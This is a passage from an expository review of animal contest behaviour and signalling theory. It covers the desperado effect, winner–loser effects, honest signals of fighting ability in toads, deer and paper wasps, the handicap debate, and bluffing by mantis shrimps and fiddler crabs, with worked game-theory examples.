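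Newly emerged honeybee queens come close to that extreme. At most one of them can inherit the colony, and they fight to the death even though they are probably related. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig also fight dangerously over the females there. Leimar and McNamara cite a comparison across species in which males had worse injuries in species with fewer females emerging per fig. Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap add that male fig wasps often use self-assessment in species where females are extremely scarce, and seem to use mutual assessment where a single mating matters less. They caution that the structure of the fig probably matters too.

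The bowl and doily spider, *Frontinella pyramitela*, allowed a more detailed test. Males rarely if ever eat, so eggs are the only important thing they compete for. In *Competitive Mate Foraging in the Bowl and Doily Spider (Frontinella pyramitela)*, Austad mated females with one normal male and one sterilised by X-rays. The first male fertilised essentially all the eggs, even when the second replaced him immediately after copulation. An unmated female is therefore very valuable to a male, and her web is hard to find.

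In 1991 Leimar, Austad and Enquist fitted a version of the SAM that includes dangerous fighting to these spiders' contests. Leimar and McNamara describe the fit as successful, including its predictions of whether a contest would end with a lethal injury or with one male giving up. This is better evidence than the honeybees provide, because the model had to account for both endings in the same species. Still, it is easier to fit a model's parameters to a set of fights than to predict new ones.

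### The desperado effect

An animal can also have nothing to lose because of how the rest of the population settles its contests. *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (Grafen, 1987) makes this argument against the "owner stays, intruder leaves" rule. If everyone respects ownership, an animal without a territory can get one only by finding it empty. Suppose a territory brings its owner 10 offspring over a lifetime, and only 2% of animals without one ever find a vacancy. Waiting for a vacancy then brings 0.2 offspring on average. Attacking an owner brings 1 if the attacker has a 10% chance of winning, even if it dies whenever it loses. If 30% found vacancies, waiting would bring 3, and attacking would be a mistake.

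The rule therefore undermines itself, because secure ownership makes a territory more valuable, and animals shut out of territories have less to lose by dying in an attempt to take one. Grafen gives three conditions for this "desperado effect", which are that territories last, animals can't breed without one, and vacancies are rare. The sunlit patches of the speckled wood butterfly meet none of them, or at most one, because patches appear and vanish within hours and males can probably mate elsewhere.

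The rule still fails if owners are the better fighters. An intruder that will otherwise never breed should attack even if it is unlikely to win, so owners have to fight rather than rely on a display that shows they would win.

The rule "escalate if larger, give way if smaller" has the same problem. It did well in the Hawk–Dove example, which assumed that each animal is the larger one in half its contests. But the smallest adult in a population is always the smaller one, and if only winners breed and adults don't grow, it has no reason to follow the rule. Grafen calls a difference "divisive" if respecting it means that some animals lose for the rest of their lives. Age is divisive if the younger animal wins, but not if the older one does, because a young animal that waits will one day be old.

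Grafen suggests that intruders often leave quietly because many of them are looking for a vacancy, or testing several owners before fighting the weakest. An observer would record many retreats and perhaps one real fight. The intruder is comparing itself with its rivals, but it uses the comparison to choose whom to attack, and it may still attack one stronger than itself.

Grafen's argument applies to contests that decide whether an animal breeds at all. Even a small animal can give way over a piece of food or one mate among many without losing its chance to breed, so the argument doesn't predict constant fighting.

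### Small animals that attack

Smaller animals sometimes start fights they will probably lose. *Why are small males aggressive?* (Morrell, Lindström and Ruxton, 2005) used a game-theory model to show that they can do this without being desperate or misjudging their chances. When a small animal's chance of winning is a little below half, it should be as aggressive as its larger opponent if resources are scarce or the disputed one is of fairly low value. If resources are plentiful, the small animal may be more aggressive, because the larger one can do better by avoiding a fight and finding an uncontested resource.

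The desert goby, an Australian fish, doesn't fit this explanation well. In *A High Aggression Strategy for Smaller Males*, Svensson, Lehtonen and Wong (2012) introduced an intruder to males that were holding nests. Smaller residents attacked sooner and harder than larger ones. The intruder's size made no difference, whether absolute or relative to the resident's. Two days' exposure to females ready to mate, which should have made the nest seem more valuable, also had no effect. Svensson and colleagues concluded that the males follow set strategies rather than adjusting to the situation. In Morrell and colleagues' model, by contrast, aggression depends on the chance of winning, which should change with the intruder.

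Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap offer a different reason for a small animal to attack quickly. A fast attack could keep the rival from finding out how weak the attacker is, and the rival might leave too soon. How quickly an animal attacks would then depend more on its own size than on the difference in size, as it did in the gobies. However, the experiment didn't test whether a fast attack confuses intruders.

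Some models favour aggression in the smallest animals, but the model in *Aggressiveness and size* predicts that animals of intermediate size benefit most from it, presumably because the smallest would usually lose anyway and the largest would usually win. In a test, male Madagascar hissing cockroaches provoked with detached antennae responded more weakly when the antennae came from larger males, which suggests that they, unlike the gobies, take account of a rival's size.

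### Misjudging one's own strength

A weaker rival may also stay because it doesn't know it is weaker. In many species, animals that have just won a contest are more likely to win the next, and animals that have just lost are more likely to lose again. Biologists call these winner and loser effects. Perkes and Laskowski (2025), in *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects*, modelled these effects as the result of animals learning about themselves.

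Bayesian updating means revising a belief according to how probable the new evidence would be if the belief were true. Suppose an animal thinks it is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that it would beat its present opponent 80% of the time if strong and 30% if weak. After a win, it should put the chance that it is strong at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%, and after a loss, at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7), or 22%.

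In the simulations, animals could see an opponent's size fairly well but had only a rough idea of their own. The more likely an animal thought it was to win, the more effort it put in. Size counted for 70% of its performance and effort for 30%. When two animals of average size met, raising one animal's effort from 0.5 to 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its chance of winning from 50% to about 76%. Because animals tried harder after a win, winning once made the next win more likely without making the animal stronger.

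In the model, recent results affected an animal's estimate of its own size more than older ones did, as experiments on real animals have also found. An animal that loses its first contest puts less effort into the second, so winning that one is stronger evidence that it is large. Beating a larger opponent also raised an animal's estimate more than beating a smaller one. A hundred contests after a staged win, animals still overrated themselves slightly on average. But in groups of five, estimates soon became more accurate, smaller animals began to yield quickly, and contests became less intense. If the model is right, misjudgement keeps a weak animal fighting mainly when it has little experience or has just had a lucky win.

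Perkes and Laskowski chose the rule that sets effort, and their model doesn't explicitly include what an animal gains or loses by winning. It shows that Bayesian learning could produce these effects, but not that selection would favour it. They acknowledge that simpler kinds of learning can produce most of the same patterns.

Dominic Johnson and James Fowler went further in 2011 with a model in which selection favours overconfidence itself. Each of two rivals claims a prize only if it believes it is the stronger. A lone claimant takes the prize without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger wins. Because the rivals misjudge each other, an animal that overrates itself will sometimes claim a prize that a stronger rival has left unclaimed. If the prize is large enough compared with the harm from fighting, these gains outweigh the fights it loses.

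The main objection to Johnson and Fowler's model is that its animals decide whether to claim a prize by considering only who is stronger, ignoring what is at stake. If the prize is worth 10 and each side loses 2 by fighting, an animal with a 40% chance of winning gains 4 − 2 = 2 on average even if its rival fights. It should therefore claim the prize even when it knows it is probably the weaker. The model's animals would do so only if they overrated themselves. An animal that weighed the prize against the losses from fighting could be just as bold while holding accurate beliefs, which it could also use for other decisions. An observer watching it fight couldn't tell the difference. The model is also limited to valuable prizes, so it gives no reason to expect overconfidence where fighting is very harmful.

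The repeated contests of Hall and colleagues suggest another advantage of optimism. In their tournament with the heaviest penalty for losing, consider a learner that starts by putting its chance of winning at 50% and acts on its average estimate. After one defeat, its estimate drops to 33% and it gives way. If its rival keeps escalating, it never fights again or finds out that it was wrong. An animal that would win 80% of its fights has a one-in-five risk of getting stuck this way. If it starts out as though it had already won four fights, it takes five straight defeats to make it give way, which happens to such an animal about one time in 3,000. This optimism leads to extra defeats for weak animals, and the most optimistic learners did worse when the penalty for losing was very high.

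Even here, other successful learners became bold without false beliefs. Their decision rule was to keep escalating until they were, for instance, 95% sure that escalating was a mistake. Both kinds of simulation support persistence against the odds in some conditions, but neither gives a strong reason to think that selection must distort an animal's view of itself.

### Whether costly fights favour comparison

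If mutual assessment saves animals from fights they would lose, it should be most useful where fights do most harm. Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) tested this hypothesis in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, a meta-analysis of 36 species. They reasoned that the harm from self-assessment would add up to a great deal over a lifetime of dangerous contests, so they expected mutual assessment in species with dangerous contests and self-assessment in the rest.

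The meta-analysis used 80 effect sizes, 40 for losers and 40 for winners. Each measures how strongly contest length correlated with a trait linked to fighting ability. Contests count as costly in the 22 species that use weapons in physical fights, and as low-cost in the 14 species that fight without weapons or make no contact.

In the high-cost group, contests lasted longer when the loser was stronger, but the winner's strength had no consistent effect. This pattern fits self-assessment, the opposite of what Massote and colleagues had expected. In the low-cost group, neither rival's strength was clearly linked to contest length on average. Five species in this group appeared to use self-assessment, five appeared to use mutual assessment, and four fitted neither.

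Massote and colleagues' explanation is that high stakes produce both the damaging fights and the self-assessment. Large weapons should evolve where winning makes a great difference to breeding success, and there an animal may have to fight whoever its opponent is. They cite a fig wasp whose defeated males rarely breed and whose fights often end in death. Some male damselflies have no weapons, can find another territory or another way to mate after losing, and do assess their opponents. Where winners and losers differ less in breeding success, selection on the assessment rule would be weaker, so species could differ in how they assess.

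This agrees with the model of fatal fighting, in which an animal without a future has no use for information about its rival. But few armed animals are in that position, and weaker stags regularly leave before making contact. Massote and colleagues had no comparable figures for the lifetime breeding success of winners and losers, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. It also fits only part of Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap's model. In that model, a more valuable prize favours self-assessment when animals lose a lot by fighting relative to the prize's value, but favours mutual assessment once the prize is large enough to make those losses relatively small.

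The result has other possible explanations. Massote and colleagues suggest that animals may be unable to gather information about a rival once they are in physical contact, or that those with bigger weapons may also be better at withstanding blows. In fiddler crabs, for example, males with a stronger grip also have claws that are tougher where rivals seize them. Armed animals might also compare strengths during displays and then fight to their own limits, as killifish seem to. Among the armed species, 91% escalated from one phase to another, compared with 71% of the others, which is consistent with such a switch.

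Weapons are also only a rough guide to cost. Mantis shrimp count as high-cost, even though their blows usually land on armour, while an exhausting wrestling match without weapons counts as low-cost, as does a butterfly's aerial display. The contrast between the groups may be smaller than it looks, because the low-cost group has only 14 species and its average link with the loser's strength narrowly missed statistical significance. The finding for armed species is also not independent of the 2019 meta-analysis by Pinto and colleagues, whose database supplied 72 of the 80 effect sizes. A more direct test would compare how many offspring winners and losers later have, but researchers have measured this in very few species.

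## Signals of strength that are hard to fake

A weak animal gains if its rival thinks it is strong, so it benefits from exaggerating any display of strength. If every animal exaggerated, the display would carry no information, and selection would favour rivals that ignored it. Yet stags respond to each other's roars and wasps to each other's faces, so something must keep weak animals from sending the same signals as strong ones.

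What stops a weak animal from faking strength depends on the signal. *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* (Hurd, 1997) distinguishes performance signals, which only some animals can produce, from strategic signals, which any animal can produce. A deep croak is a performance signal, because a small toad can't croak as deeply as a large one. A dark patch of feathers is a strategic signal, so a weak animal will refrain from using it only if using it would leave the animal worse off.

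### Croaks and body size

Male common toads clasp females and ride on their backs until they spawn, while other males try to push them off. Large males are harder to dislodge and have deeper croaks, because pitch in frogs and toads depends on the shape and mass of the larynx. Nick Davies and Tim Halliday tested whether attackers use pitch to judge a defender's size in *Deep croaks and fighting assessment in toads* (1978). They silenced males that were holding females, let medium-sized rivals attack, and played recorded croaks from a loudspeaker. Rivals attacked less when they heard a large male's croaks, whether the silent defender was large or small. But when the croak was the same, they attacked small defenders more than large ones, so pitch was not their only cue. They may also have judged the strength of the defender's kick.

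By contrast, Bee (2002), in *Territorial male bullfrogs (Rana catesbeiana) do not assess fighting ability*, found that a rival's apparent size had no significant effect on how strongly males responded or how soon they stopped responding. Neither did the males' own size. Bee played artificial calls to 82 males from a loudspeaker floating six metres away. Twenty-four heard 95 Hz calls imitating a very large rival, 24 heard 125 Hz calls imitating a very small one, and 34 heard calls at the same pitch as their own. Bullfrogs can hear much smaller differences in pitch than these. The experiment had at least a 90% chance of detecting effects as large as those in earlier studies of other frogs.

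The experiment could have missed some intimidated males, because Bee counted only tests in which the male gave at least one aggressive call at the start. Eight of the twelve males that gave none had heard the large rival. Five of those eight responded to the same call later, so Bee thought something other than the rival's size had probably kept them quiet. Bullfrogs do seem to judge size, since males that wrestle are closer in size than males that settle a contest by display. They may judge it by sight, or combine pitch with other cues that a loudspeaker lacks.

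### What a roar reveals

A stag's roaring offers several possible cues to his strength, including how fast he can keep it up. In *The roaring of red deer and the evolution of honest advertisement* (1979), Clutton-Brock and Albon reported that better fighters roared at higher rates and that stags rarely fought rivals they could not out-roar. Roaring is tiring, so a stag in poor condition can't sustain a high rate. Testing a rival is tiring too, because a challenger has to roar at his own full rate to make a harem holder do the same.

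Pitch is a poor cue in this species. Reby and McComb analysed a large set of roars from wild red deer and found that pitch did not indicate weight among adult stags. They expected more from the resonances of the vocal tract, the tube of air between the larynx and the lips. These resonances strengthen some frequencies in the roar and weaken others. If the tract is roughly a uniform tube of length L, closed at the larynx, the strengthened frequencies are spaced

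Δf = v/(2L)

apart, where v is the speed of sound, about 350 metres per second in warm, moist air. A tract 50 cm long gives a spacing of 350 Hz, and one 55 cm long gives 318 Hz. A longer tract therefore has lower resonances that are closer together, and a larger animal usually has a longer tract.

Deer can change the length of the tube, however. Fallow deer bucks pull the larynx down towards the breastbone as they groan, which lengthens the tract by 52% on average, according to *Intrasexual selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration*. The 50 cm tract would stretch to 76 cm and its resonances would be 230 Hz apart, so the buck would sound much larger than he is. But a rival that stretches a 55 cm tract by the same proportion gets a spacing of 209 Hz and still sounds larger. A buck that didn't stretch would sound smaller than either, so selection should favour stretching in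 every male. Once they all stretch, the breastbone limits how far each can lower his larynx, and the lowest resonances a buck can reach remain an accurate guide to his size. *Roaring High and Low* (Passilongo, Reby and colleagues, 2013) describes the same combination of a stretched vocal tract and honest resonances in Iberian red deer.

Deer also respond to these differences. In one playback experiment, researchers altered the resonances of recorded red deer roars to simulate callers of different sizes. When the caller seemed larger, stags paid more attention, replied with more roars, and stretched their own vocal tracts further. *Do Red Deer Stags Use Roar Fundamental Frequency to Assess Rivals?* describes a similar experiment on pitch with eight Scottish stags. Pitch made no difference to how many roars they gave, whether they approached, or how long they looked. With so few stags, the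 experiment could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one. Fallow bucks respond to a wider range of cues. Pitcher, Briefer and McElligott found that they treated groans as less threatening when the sound suggested a smaller or more tired caller.

These results show that deer can tell a rival's size from his call, but not that they give up because of it. The red deer stags replied more vigorously to a caller that seemed larger. That could be the best response to a serious challenge for a stag with a harem to defend, but calls played through a loudspeaker can't escalate into a fight, so the experiment couldn't show when he would leave.

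Weapons can also indicate strength. Leimar and McNamara cite evidence that weapons in many species evolved from short, sharp, dangerous forms into large, complex ones that rivals inspect or use for pushing. This has not happened where fights are deadly. The stings of honeybee queens and the jaws of male fig wasps remain efficient at killing, as expected where the loser has little or no future.

### What a bluffer can lose

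Enquist showed in 1985 that strategic signals can be honest, even though they seem much easier to fake because any weak animal can send them. In the simplest version of his model, two animals compete for a prize worth V. Each is either strong or weak, and a strong animal always beats a weak one. Each knows its own strength but not its rival's. At the same moment, each gives one of two displays, neither of which takes any effort. By convention, one display indicates strength and the other weakness, but the meanings could be swapped.

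If both animals give the same display, they then attack at once. If one signals strength and the other weakness, the one that signalled weakness flees. The other pauses to let it leave, and attacks only if it stays.

Suppose winning is worth V = 10. An honest weak animal flees from strong rivals unharmed and gets 0. It has to fight other weak animals, and it wins half the time but loses c = 2 in every fight, so it averages 5 − 2 = 3. A weak animal that bluffs scares other weak animals away and gets the full 10, which is V/2 + c = 7 more than it would get by being honest. But a strong rival takes the bluffer for an equal and attacks immediately, so the bluffer loses D = 20 even if it then flees.

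| Payoff to a weak animal | against a weak rival | against a strong rival |
|---|---|---|
| Signals honestly | 3 | 0 |
| Bluffs | 10 | −20 |

If 30% of rivals are strong, bluffing brings an extra 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 from weak rivals but loses 0.3 × 20 = 6 to strong ones, so honesty does better. If only 20% are strong, the gain is 5.6 and the loss is 4, and weak animals should bluff. The two are equal when the share of strong rivals is

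(V/2 + c)/(V/2 + c + D) = 7/27,

or about 26%. Strong animals have their own reason to be honest. If one signalled weakness, weak rivals would attack it instead of running away, and it would have to fight for prizes it could have had for nothing.

In this model, no animal has to detect a bluff. A strong animal reacts to a bluffer as it would to any strong rival, and that reaction is dangerous only to a weak animal. In Hurd's 1997 version of the game, a strong animal has to strike first, without waiting to see whether its rival will run, because it gets hurt if it pauses while a strong rival attacks. If pausing were safe, it could pause every time, bluffers would escape unharmed, and honest signalling would break down.

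A more valuable prize makes honesty harder to sustain. If the prize rises to 40 and the harm from fighting stays the same, the bluffer gains 22 from each weak rival, and signals stay honest only if more than 52% of rivals are strong. Effortless signals should therefore work best in contests over small prizes. Hurd gives the example of a few seeds at a bird feeder, where the harm from one fast peck can exceed the value of the food. Consistent with this, flocks settle minor disputes using badges of status, which are markings such as dark throat patches that indicate rank.

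### Paper wasps with painted faces

Queens of the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* have a badge of status on their faces. Some faces are plain yellow, and others are broken up by black spots with wavy edges. Queens with more broken patterns tend to be larger and higher-ranking. The black spots take no obvious extra resources to produce, which raises the question of why weak queens don't have broken patterns too.

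In an experiment published in 2004, Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale used model-aeroplane paint to make some wasps' facial patterns more broken and others' less broken (Milius, *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*). Control wasps got paint that preserved their natural pattern. Unpainted wasps fought for an unusually long time with wasps whose pattern had changed, but not with the controls.

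Tibbetts and Dale's result left open how a wasp could know that its rival was cheating. Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, suspected that the wasp compares its rival's face with how the rival behaves. They varied the two separately by painting some faces to look like those in the top quarter of the population and giving some wasps a substance that mimics juvenile hormone, which makes queens more dominant. Each treated wasp then spent two hours with an untreated stranger of almost exactly the same weight. They ran 81 trials, about 20 for each combination.

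| Treatment | Attacks from the rival | Settling who was dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Neither changed | Few | Normal |
| Stronger face only | More | Rank more often reversed |
| Stronger behaviour only | Few | Often unresolved |
| Both changed | Few | Normal |

The wasps that received both treatments had false faces but came to no harm, because they behaved as strongly as they looked. A mismatch between appearance and behavior caused trouble in either direction. A queen that behaved more strongly than she looked had difficulty getting her rival to submit.

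Tibbetts and Izzo argue that the rival's extra aggression serves her own interest. A wasp whose opponent looks strong but acts weak has a good chance of dominating her, so she benefits from continuing the contest to find out whether she can. This avoids the difficulty of explaining the aggression as punishment, which would require the wasp to risk injury for a benefit that others share. The bluffer also suffers from her rival's self-interest in Enquist's model. However, the wasp attacks because she doubts the signal, unlike the rival in Enquist's model, which attacks because it believes it.

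Tibbetts and Izzo argue that a wasp's face is still useful as a signal because rivals test it only when enough is at stake. They go by the face alone, even when it is false, in brief contests over minor prizes, but challenge it when the contest is longer or the prize is valuable. This may also explain why experiments on badges in birds disagree, since some birds with altered badges rose in rank without being challenged, while others were challenged and did not rise.

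The experiment counted bites, grapples and mounts, but not injuries or offspring, so it doesn't establish that the extra aggression outweighs what a bluffer gains in minor contests. The answer could also differ between populations of this species, because facial patterns vary much less in some than in others.

### Whether an honest signal must be wasteful

The best-known explanation of honest signals is the handicap principle, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. In his view, a signal is credible because it is wasteful. An animal advertises an ability by using some of it up, much as a rich person proves their wealth by squandering money. *Honest Signaling* (Hurd, 2010) reports that theorists such as Maynard Smith were very sceptical of the idea until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a formal model in which such signals were stable.

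Critics accept that losses from displaying can keep signals honest, but deny that an honest animal has to suffer them. The next table illustrates this. An animal displays only if it gains more from being thought strong than it loses by displaying.

| Gain if believed: strong, weak | Loss from displaying: strong, weak | Which animals display |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 4, 14 | Only the strong |
| 10, 10 | 0, 14 | Only the strong |
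| 10, 10 | 4, 4 | Both |
| 20, 10 | 14, 14 | Only the strong |

The signal is just as honest in the second row as in the first, although strong animals give up nothing. In the third row they give up 4, as in the first, but the signal is useless because displaying is worthwhile for weak animals too. In the first two rows, weak animals don't display because they would lose 14, so they never actually bear that loss. The last row reflects an argument by Tom Getty. Models like Grafen's usually assume that strong and weak animals gain equally from being believed, but a male in better condition may turn a successful courtship into more offspring. A display could then be honest even if it were equally demanding for both.

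The most thorough attack on Zahavi's idea is Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó's *The Handicap Principle: how an erroneous hypothesis became a scientific principle* (2020). It argues that Grafen's model does not vindicate Zahavi, because signals in the model are kept honest by trade-offs that differ between animals in good and poor condition, not by waste. In 2023, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues supported this argument with a general method for calculating what honest animals lose by signalling in such models. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* shows that these animals can lose, break even or gain by signalling, and that this does not affect whether the signal is stable. Stability depends on how much worse off an animal would be if it signalled more or less than it does.

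The critics are right about the logic. Signals can be honest without honest animals wasting anything, as the second row shows, and such waste doesn't guarantee honesty, as the third row shows. It is less clear how much this changes for a biologist studying real signals. A penalty that deters cheats but that no animal suffers looks very much like a handicap, and Hurd suggested in 2010 that it is more useful to ask how well a model matches real signals than to argue over whether to call it a handicap.

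Signals that seem impossible to fake may also be honest partly because exaggeration would harm the animal. In *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry question whether evidence of a fixed bodily link between quality and signal counts against costly signalling theory. Such a link could have evolved because animals whose signals exaggerated their quality did worse. A toad, for example, might in principle grow a larynx that is oversized for its body. If toads have already deepened their croaks as far as is beneficial, their pitch is honest both because of physics and because a larger larynx would do them more harm than good. The distinction between performance and strategic signals is then less sharp than it looks, although it still describes what an animal can do during a given contest.

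In contests, the weaker animals can even end up as the ones using a display that reduces the performer's payoff. A strong animal has less to gain from avoiding a fight, because it would win most fights with little harm to itself. Using the numbers from Enquist's example, suppose that half the animals are strong and that a strong animal loses 1 by fighting a weak one. Signalling strength prevents that loss in half its contests, which saves it 0.5 on average. If the display reduces its payoff by more than 0.5, strong animals should stop using it. Weak animals average 1.5 in the honest population, so they could accept a loss of up to 1.5 from a display that keeps strong rivals from attacking them at once. If one of the two displays reduces the performer's payoff by between 0.5 and 1.5, honest signalling is stable only when weak animals use that display to signal weakness.

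In Hurd's 1997 model, weak animals can be the ones that give the more demanding display, even if strong animals could give it more easily. This arrangement seems unlikely to last, because weak animals would abandon the display as soon as an effortless alternative was available. Hurd concluded that signals of fighting ability should either be effortless conventions or demand more of weaker animals. Wasps' faces, which are apparently effortless for all, fit this conclusion. The model doesn't cover deep croaks or fast roaring, because it assumes that every animal can produce either display. By 2010, Hurd judged that models based on physical constraints, including the sequential assessment model, had better empirical support than handicap models.

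### Why threats are harder to explain

Animals also signal what they are about to do or how much they want the prize. Biologists agree less about these signals than about signals of strength. A rival can't easily check how hungry an animal is, because hunger can change within an hour and no body part limits how it is signalled, the way a stag's vocal tract limits how he can roar.

Early game theorists expected signals of intent to be worthless. An animal in a war of attrition does best to hide how long it will persist, and if a threat did make rivals leave, animals with no intention of fighting would use it too. In 1979, Peter Caryl found support for this in studies of birds. Few if any threat displays led to an attack more than half the time, and different displays by the same species predicted attack about equally well. Some predicted retreat as well as they predicted attack. According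 to Hurd, reviews in the early 2000s found that threats do consistently predict escalation, but not very well.

Enquist's argument suggests why threats might predict attacks at all. A well-fed animal that threatens as fiercely as a hungry one risks provoking a hungry rival that is ready to attack. Suppose the food is worth 6 to the well-fed animal and c is still 2. By bluffing, it gains 3 + 2 = 5 against other well-fed animals. If it loses 20 when a hungry rival attacks, honesty is stable when more than 20% of rivals are hungry. But the hungry rival need not be any stronger, and the bluffer may be able to escape before it loses much. If it loses only 5, more than half of its rivals must be hungry to keep it honest. Whether threats are honest therefore depends on how dangerous it is to back down late, which probably varies between species and is hard to measure.

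Some threats make it more dangerous to back down late. An animal that displays within reach of its rival, or in a posture that exposes it to a blow, loses nothing if the rival retreats but may be badly hurt if the rival attacks. An animal that isn't prepared to fight therefore has good reason to avoid such displays, although some use them anyway, as the next section describes.

A threat can also be useful to the receiver when an attack seldom follows. Suppose an animal wants food worth 6 and would lose 20 if attacked, and that its rival will either attack or leave. The animal should stay as long as the chance of an attack is below 6/26, or 23%. A display that raises the chance from 15% to 30% should make it leave, even though the rival would not have attacked 70% of the time. Caryl's figures are therefore compatible with threats that change what receivers do.

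Observations of birds broadly support this view. Leimar and McNamara report that more motivated birds tend to use higher-level threats, as they should if threats contain some information. But they point out that the models don't match the details of what animals do. Birds often give long sequences of different threats, and attacks don't reliably follow them. Nor has anyone conclusively explained why one species should need several threat displays when two would be enough to separate animals that are ready to fight from those that are not.

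## Bluffing and what keeps it in check

Mantis shrimps must shed their armour to grow. Until the new armour hardens, a mantis shrimp can't strike effectively, and a rival's blow could easily injure it. Even so, a newly moulted animal in a burrow often spreads its striking limbs at an intruder, the same threat a hard-shelled resident makes. Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell described this bluff in 1983, in the species that Green and Patek later used to test assessment models.

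Until then, most biologists had thought that bluffing within a species should be rare or impossible, according to the University of Rochester. Eldridge Adams, Caldwell's graduate student, watched hundreds of confrontations between these mantis shrimps in Panama. In 1990, Adams and Caldwell reported that a bluff was more likely to work if the bluffer was larger than its opponent. Intruders have reason to take the threat seriously because most residents they meet are between moults and able to fight.

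### Threats from the weakest and the strongest

In 1995, Adams and Mike Mesterton-Gibbons used a game-theory model to show that bluffs can persist in a stable system of threats. Each animal in the model knows its own strength but not its opponent's. Threatening makes an animal easier to injure if the opponent attacks. At the stable outcome, the strongest animals threaten honestly, the weakest bluff, and those in between don't threaten.

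An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a burrow is worth 10, and half of intruders leave when the resident threatens them and half attack anyway. The first column of figures is what the resident gains by scaring off an intruder that would otherwise have attacked. The second is the extra harm it suffers if the intruder attacks, because making the threat left it exposed.

| Resident | Gain if the intruder leaves | Extra loss if it attacks | Average effect of threatening |
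|---|---|---|---|
| Newly moulted | 10 | 6 | +2 |
| Middling | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Strong | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |

The newly moulted animal gains most from a successful threat because it would lose its burrow to any intruder that attacked. A middling animal could usually keep its burrow by fighting, so it gains little from a successful threat and still risks a serious injury. The strong animal gains even less but risks nothing.

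If only a third of intruders left when threatened, a newly moulted animal would lose 0.7 on average by threatening and should stop. A strong animal would still gain by threatening, so the threat would again be an honest signal of strength. Whether the weakest animals bluff therefore depends on how many rivals are willing to stay when threatened.

### When a threat is worth testing

An intruder that faces a threat can leave, which gains it nothing, or stay and test whether the resident can fight. Suppose that testing wins it a prize worth V if the threat is false and loses it c if the threat is honest. If a fraction f of threats are false, testing brings fV − (1 − f)c on average, so it is worthwhile when

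f > c/(V + c).

For V = 10 and c = 5, the intruder should test if more than a third of threats are false. If a brief first contact can expose a bluffer, and c is only 1, the intruder should test if more than 9% are false.

The weak resident faces a similar choice. If it gives up at once, it gets nothing. If it bluffs, it keeps the prize unless an intruder tests it, in which case it loses the prize and suffers harm d. Bluffing is worthwhile as long as the fraction of intruders that test is below V/(V + d). To remove the advantage of bluffing, intruders need to test only 20% of threats when being caught is very dangerous (d = 40), but 91% when a bluffer can escape almost unharmed (d = 1).

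Together, these two thresholds can hold honest and false threats in balance. Suppose 60% of residents are strong and all of them threaten. If every weak resident bluffed, 40% of threats would be false and intruders with c = 5 would gain by testing. If only three-quarters of the weak residents bluffed, a third of threats would be false, and testing and leaving would be equally good. When bluffing rises above this level, intruders gain by testing, and bluffing stops being worthwhile. When it falls below, testing becomes a mistake, and as intruders stop doing it, bluffing becomes worthwhile again. The two behaviours may rise and fall in cycles rather than settle, but neither can take over. *Costs and benefits of increased weapon size differ*, a study of crayfish, cites a model by Számadó in which some dishonesty likewise persists as part of a stable strategy.

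If fewer than a third of residents are weak, though, all the weak ones can bluff and it still won't be worthwhile for these intruders to test them. Honest residents then protect the bluffers, because an intruder that tested every resident would often meet one able to hurt it.

### Fiddler crabs with regrown claws

A male fiddler crab has one greatly enlarged claw, which he waves at females and uses to fight other males over burrows. If he loses it in a fight or to a predator, he grows another of about the same length, but it is permanently weaker. In the two-toned fiddler crab, a regrown claw has less muscle than an original of the same size, produces less force from the same amount of muscle, and has poorer leverage, according to *Building a dishonest signal*. In 2000, Patricia Backwell and colleagues reported that males with regrown claws could deter rivals from fighting even though they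 were worse fighters.

Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, tested how well claw length indicates strength in *Uca mjoebergi*, a small Australian fiddler crab. They measured how hard each crab pinched and how much force it took to pull the crab out of an artificial burrow. Original claws pinched harder than regrown ones. After accounting for body size, males with longer original claws also pinched harder and held onto the burrow more firmly, but the length of a regrown claw had no clear link to either.

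In the wild, the effect of a regrown claw depended on whether its owner was the intruder or the resident. When both males had original claws, the resident won 92 of 98 fights. When the intruder's claw was regrown, the resident won 38 of 44, so intruders did no worse with a false signal. But residents with regrown claws won only 24 of 34. Lailvaux and colleagues suggest that an intruder can choose a resident he has a good chance of beating, while a resident has to face whichever intruder challenges him.

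Rivals don't seem to recognise a regrown claw by sight. Reaney, Milner and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of claw regeneration on territory ownership and mating success*, watched marked burrows in the same species for 30 minutes each. Wandering males challenged 28 of 77 residents with regrown claws and 27 of 86 with original ones, not a significant difference. Only 7.4% of males in this population had regrown claws.

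The bluffers still did worse in the long run. In 20 of 27 pairs of neighbours of similar size, the male with the regrown claw lost his burrow first. When Reaney and colleagues moved males away from their burrows, 30 of 44 with original claws got a new burrow by evicting another male, compared with 18 of 44 with regrown claws. The rest evicted females or found empty burrows, and they took about as long to do so.

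None of the 33 matings that Reaney and colleagues observed involved a male with a regrown claw, which they attribute to these males having poorer burrows. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if 7.4% of males have regrown claws, about one in 13 samples of 33 matings would include none by chance. Males with regrown claws lose their burrows faster, which is better evidence that a regrown claw is a poor substitute for an original one. It also helps explain why males don't grow weak claws in the first place.

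### Fighting rivals that might be bluffing

In *Fighting with an unreliable weapon*, Muramatsu and Koga studied a Japanese population of another species, *Uca lactea*, in which false claws were more common. They recorded 138 fights among 139 males, 29 of whom (21%) had regrown claws. Fights could progress from contact to interlocked claws, and then to one male trying to fling the other.

Males with regrown claws won 15 of the 36 fights against original claws that had a clear winner. They won 13 of the 22 fights in which their claw was longer, but only 2 of the 14 in which it was shorter. Muramatsu and Koga used a statistical model of the fights to estimate that a male with a regrown claw would beat a rival whose original claw was the same size 29% of the time, and that he would need a claw about 2 mm longer to have an even chance.

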